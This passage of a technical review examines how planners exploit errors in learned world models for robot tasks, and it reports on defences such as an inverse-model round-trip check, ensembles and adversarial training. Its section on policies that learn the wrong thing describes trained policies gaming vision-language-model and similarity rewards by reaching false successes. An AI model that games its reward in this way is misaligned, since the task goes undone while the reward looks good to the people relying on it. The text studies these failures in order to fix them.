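The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 over the search. On Wall, in round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to the latent cost of their real outcomes, but in round 20 only 44% did. Tripling the number of candidates per round brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks.

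Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will succeed but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, inputs optimised to fool a classifier. Of the problems that a planner's plan solves in at least one search round, the adversarial rate is the share that its final plan fails to solve. For CEM, this rate was 52% on Wall, 16% on the cube task and 7% in TwoRoom.

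They also tested model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with better scores. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven had adversarial rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had at most 8%.

A fault in the training data caused much of the problem on Wall. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the conflict by choosing actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. The 52% adversarial rate is therefore a poor guide to how CEM behaves with clean data, although LeWorldModel also had a high rate, 47%, in Reacher.

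CEM looked safer in an earlier study, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which compared it with a planner that improves its actions by gradient descent through DINO-WM. On 50 PointMaze problems, more gradient steps lowered the predicted cost but not the latent cost of the real outcome. CEM lowered both, with almost no gap between them. Tian and colleagues also found an adversarial rate of 0% for CEM with DINO-WM in PointMaze, but the Wall results show that these findings don't extend to every task.

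Search can go wrong even with perfect predictions. In Ma and colleagues' kitchen tests, where the simulator supplied the outcomes, a larger search improved performance with VIP but often reduced it with R3M and ResNet. With several of the encoders they compared, the robot's pose on average ended up farther from the pose in the goal image. They attribute this to local minima in the latent distance that are unrelated to the task.

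### The round-trip check

A planner can check whether its planned actions are consistent with the future it predicts. In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) trained an inverse model to infer each action from the predicted latents before and after it. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. Across four world models and six tasks, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary planning with substantially less computation.

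The world models that Tian and colleagues studied predict one latent for every five actions. Many action sequences lead from one latent to the next. For example, moves of 2, −1, 0, 1 and 0 end in the same place as moves of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. In TwoRoom, an inverse model explained 96% of the variance in the sum of the five actions but predicted the individual actions no better than always guessing their mean.

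Their round-trip check therefore compares sums. Let s(a_t) be the sum of the actions in block t, and g the inverse model's estimate of it. For a plan of H blocks, the mismatch is

r = (1/H) Σ_t ||g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t)||²

and the planner minimises

ĉ + β (σ_ĉ/σ_r) r

where ĉ is the usual latent cost. The ratio of standard deviations across the current candidates puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets the weight of the check. The check has no pass mark and doesn't filter finished plans. It changes which candidates survive each round.

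The table gives success rates. "Single actions" is the target used in *ACID*, as reimplemented by Tian and colleagues.

| Task | CEM | Single actions | Round trip | CEM, replanning | Single actions, replanning | Round trip, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 64% | 76% | 88% | 76% | 89% |
| Cube | 64% | 71% | 79% | 70% | 75% | 81% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 78% | 81% | 85% | 83% | 87% |

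On Wall, the check cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 10% without corrected data. With replanning, the check made little difference on Wall, because the standard test stops each search after 10 rounds and the agent can recover with a second plan. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

The check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, significantly for five of them. MPPI with the world model JEPA-WM gained the most, rising from 56% to 94% on Wall. None of the planners with low rates improved significantly, and some did worse. JEPA-WM with CEM fell from 67% to 52% on Push-T, and DINO-WM fell from 100% to 92% in PointMaze. Measuring the adversarial rate first, on about 50 problems in a simulator, shows whether the check is likely to help.

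More search can still lower success with the check in place, as it did on Wall, where doubling the rounds reduced success from 76% to 65%. The check also can't detect the other two routes, because when a plan really leads to a look-alike view or a matching arm pose, the prediction is correct.

### Policies that learn the wrong thing

Training a policy is also a search, and it can last for hundreds of thousands of steps. The reward adds up over an attempt, so a policy can earn more by reaching a false success early than by finishing the task later. Suppose a detector gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the task looks done, and an attempt lasts 100 steps. A policy that reaches a misleading view at step 20 receives 80, while one that finishes the task at step 60 receives 40.

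*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows a policy exploiting errors in rewards from a vision-language model. The model returned a yes-or-no reward based on the camera views so far, the instruction and a general prompt. A policy trained only on these rewards collected more and more of them but never completed the task. In a nut-assembly example, the model returned a yes before the task was done. Success classifiers that stay fixed during training fail in the same way, which is why VICE keeps retraining its classifier on the agent's own views.

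Rewards based on similarity have the same weakness. Two examples are the crossed-arms humanoid of Rocamonde and colleagues and the agents in *FOUNDER* that only appeared to run.

### Penalties for unfamiliar latents

In You and colleagues' TwoRoom tests, penalizing unfamiliar latents helped far less than the graph cost did. Such a penalty should help if the planner exploits predictions unlike anything in the training data.

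Tian and colleagues found that the bad predictions usually resemble the training data. The predicted end of an adversarial plan was as close to the training data as a real image's latent in all but one case on Wall and in 95% of cases on the cube task. They then measured how often a score rated a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, where guessing gives 50%. Distance to the nearest training latent reached 47% on Wall and 46% on the cube task. The best of the other novelty scores reached 56% and 63%.

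Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised CEM's success on Wall from 39% to 52% but lowered it on the cube task and in TwoRoom. On the cube task, only 3% of actions were out of range without the limit, so most adversarial plans combined in-range actions in ways the model predicted badly.

### Training on what the planner finds

Another defence is to train on the inputs the planner produces. Training Singh's step-count network on imagined latents didn't make it a reliable planning cost on the released weights.

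Agrawal and colleagues retrained the world model instead. One version executes the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and adds the real outcomes to the training data. The other, adversarial training, shifts recorded latents and actions slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the correct next latent anyway. It needs no simulator. The success rates, all with replanning, were:

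| Task | Gradient planner | Retrained on its plans | Adversarial training | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Retraining on the planner's own plans helped only in PointMaze, and even there it didn't shrink the gap between predicted and real cost. Adversarial training reduced that gap and smoothed the cost, which removed many local minima. But adversarial training works on the world model's predictions, so an encoder that confuses two real views would still confuse them.

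### Ensembles and shorter searches

LEXA's explorer seeks out states where separately trained networks disagree. A learner can instead avoid such states by subtracting the disagreement u from the reward:

r̃ = r − λu

*MOPO* (2020), which trains policies inside a learned model of recorded data, did significantly better with such a penalty than without one. A penalty based on the variance that the networks themselves predict matched it on standard data and did better on tasks outside the data's range. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (2020) applies the idea to latents. Its guarantee that the penalised return never exceeds the true return requires u to be at least as large as the real model error, but in practice u is a heuristic estimate.

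*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) weights a penalty by how much networks that estimate future return disagree at the last predicted latent. The weight grows when the disagreement is high compared with recent plans. The paper treats disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty rather than a calibrated estimate of error.

On Wall, penalising disagreement among five predictors raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 61%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, and the conflicting positions may have caused errors in all five.

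Stopping the search early requires no extra computation. Tian and colleagues chose the stopping round on separate problems and got success rates of 56% on Wall, 68% on the cube task and 77% in TwoRoom. The round-trip check did better on all three after the full 30 rounds. The right stopping point also depends on the task, and it can't be identified from the predicted cost, which keeps falling as the search continues.

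### A second reading of the outcome

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example from Push-T in which CEM lowered LeWorldModel's latent cost to 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's actions. The plan's largest action was 2.32 times the expert's. A plan can differ from a demonstration and still work, so this example alone doesn't prove a failure.

The LEAP planner adds a second cost to the latent cost. A small decoder, trained on 9,000 latents with known states, reads the predicted state from each of the last two latents. The second cost is ten times the average squared difference between these states and the goal state. A plan then has a low total cost only if its latent is close to the goal's and its decoded state matches the goal state.

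Across four tasks, the average success rate rose from 77.5% with CEM to 94.8% with LEAP. But LEAP also starts its search from a network trained on expert actions, uses gradients and limits the size of the actions, so the second objective may account for only part of the gain. LEAP also needs the goal as numbers, which is less convenient than using an image.

The decoder and the distance use the same predicted latent, so if the world model wrongly predicts that the puck reaches its target, both costs will be low. A separate image encoder would give a more independent check, but it needs an image, and LeWorldModel predicts only latents. The separate encoder could check the real view after the robot has acted, or supply a second reward for a policy. Both encoders could still be wrong when the arm hides the puck, and a second camera would help more in that case.
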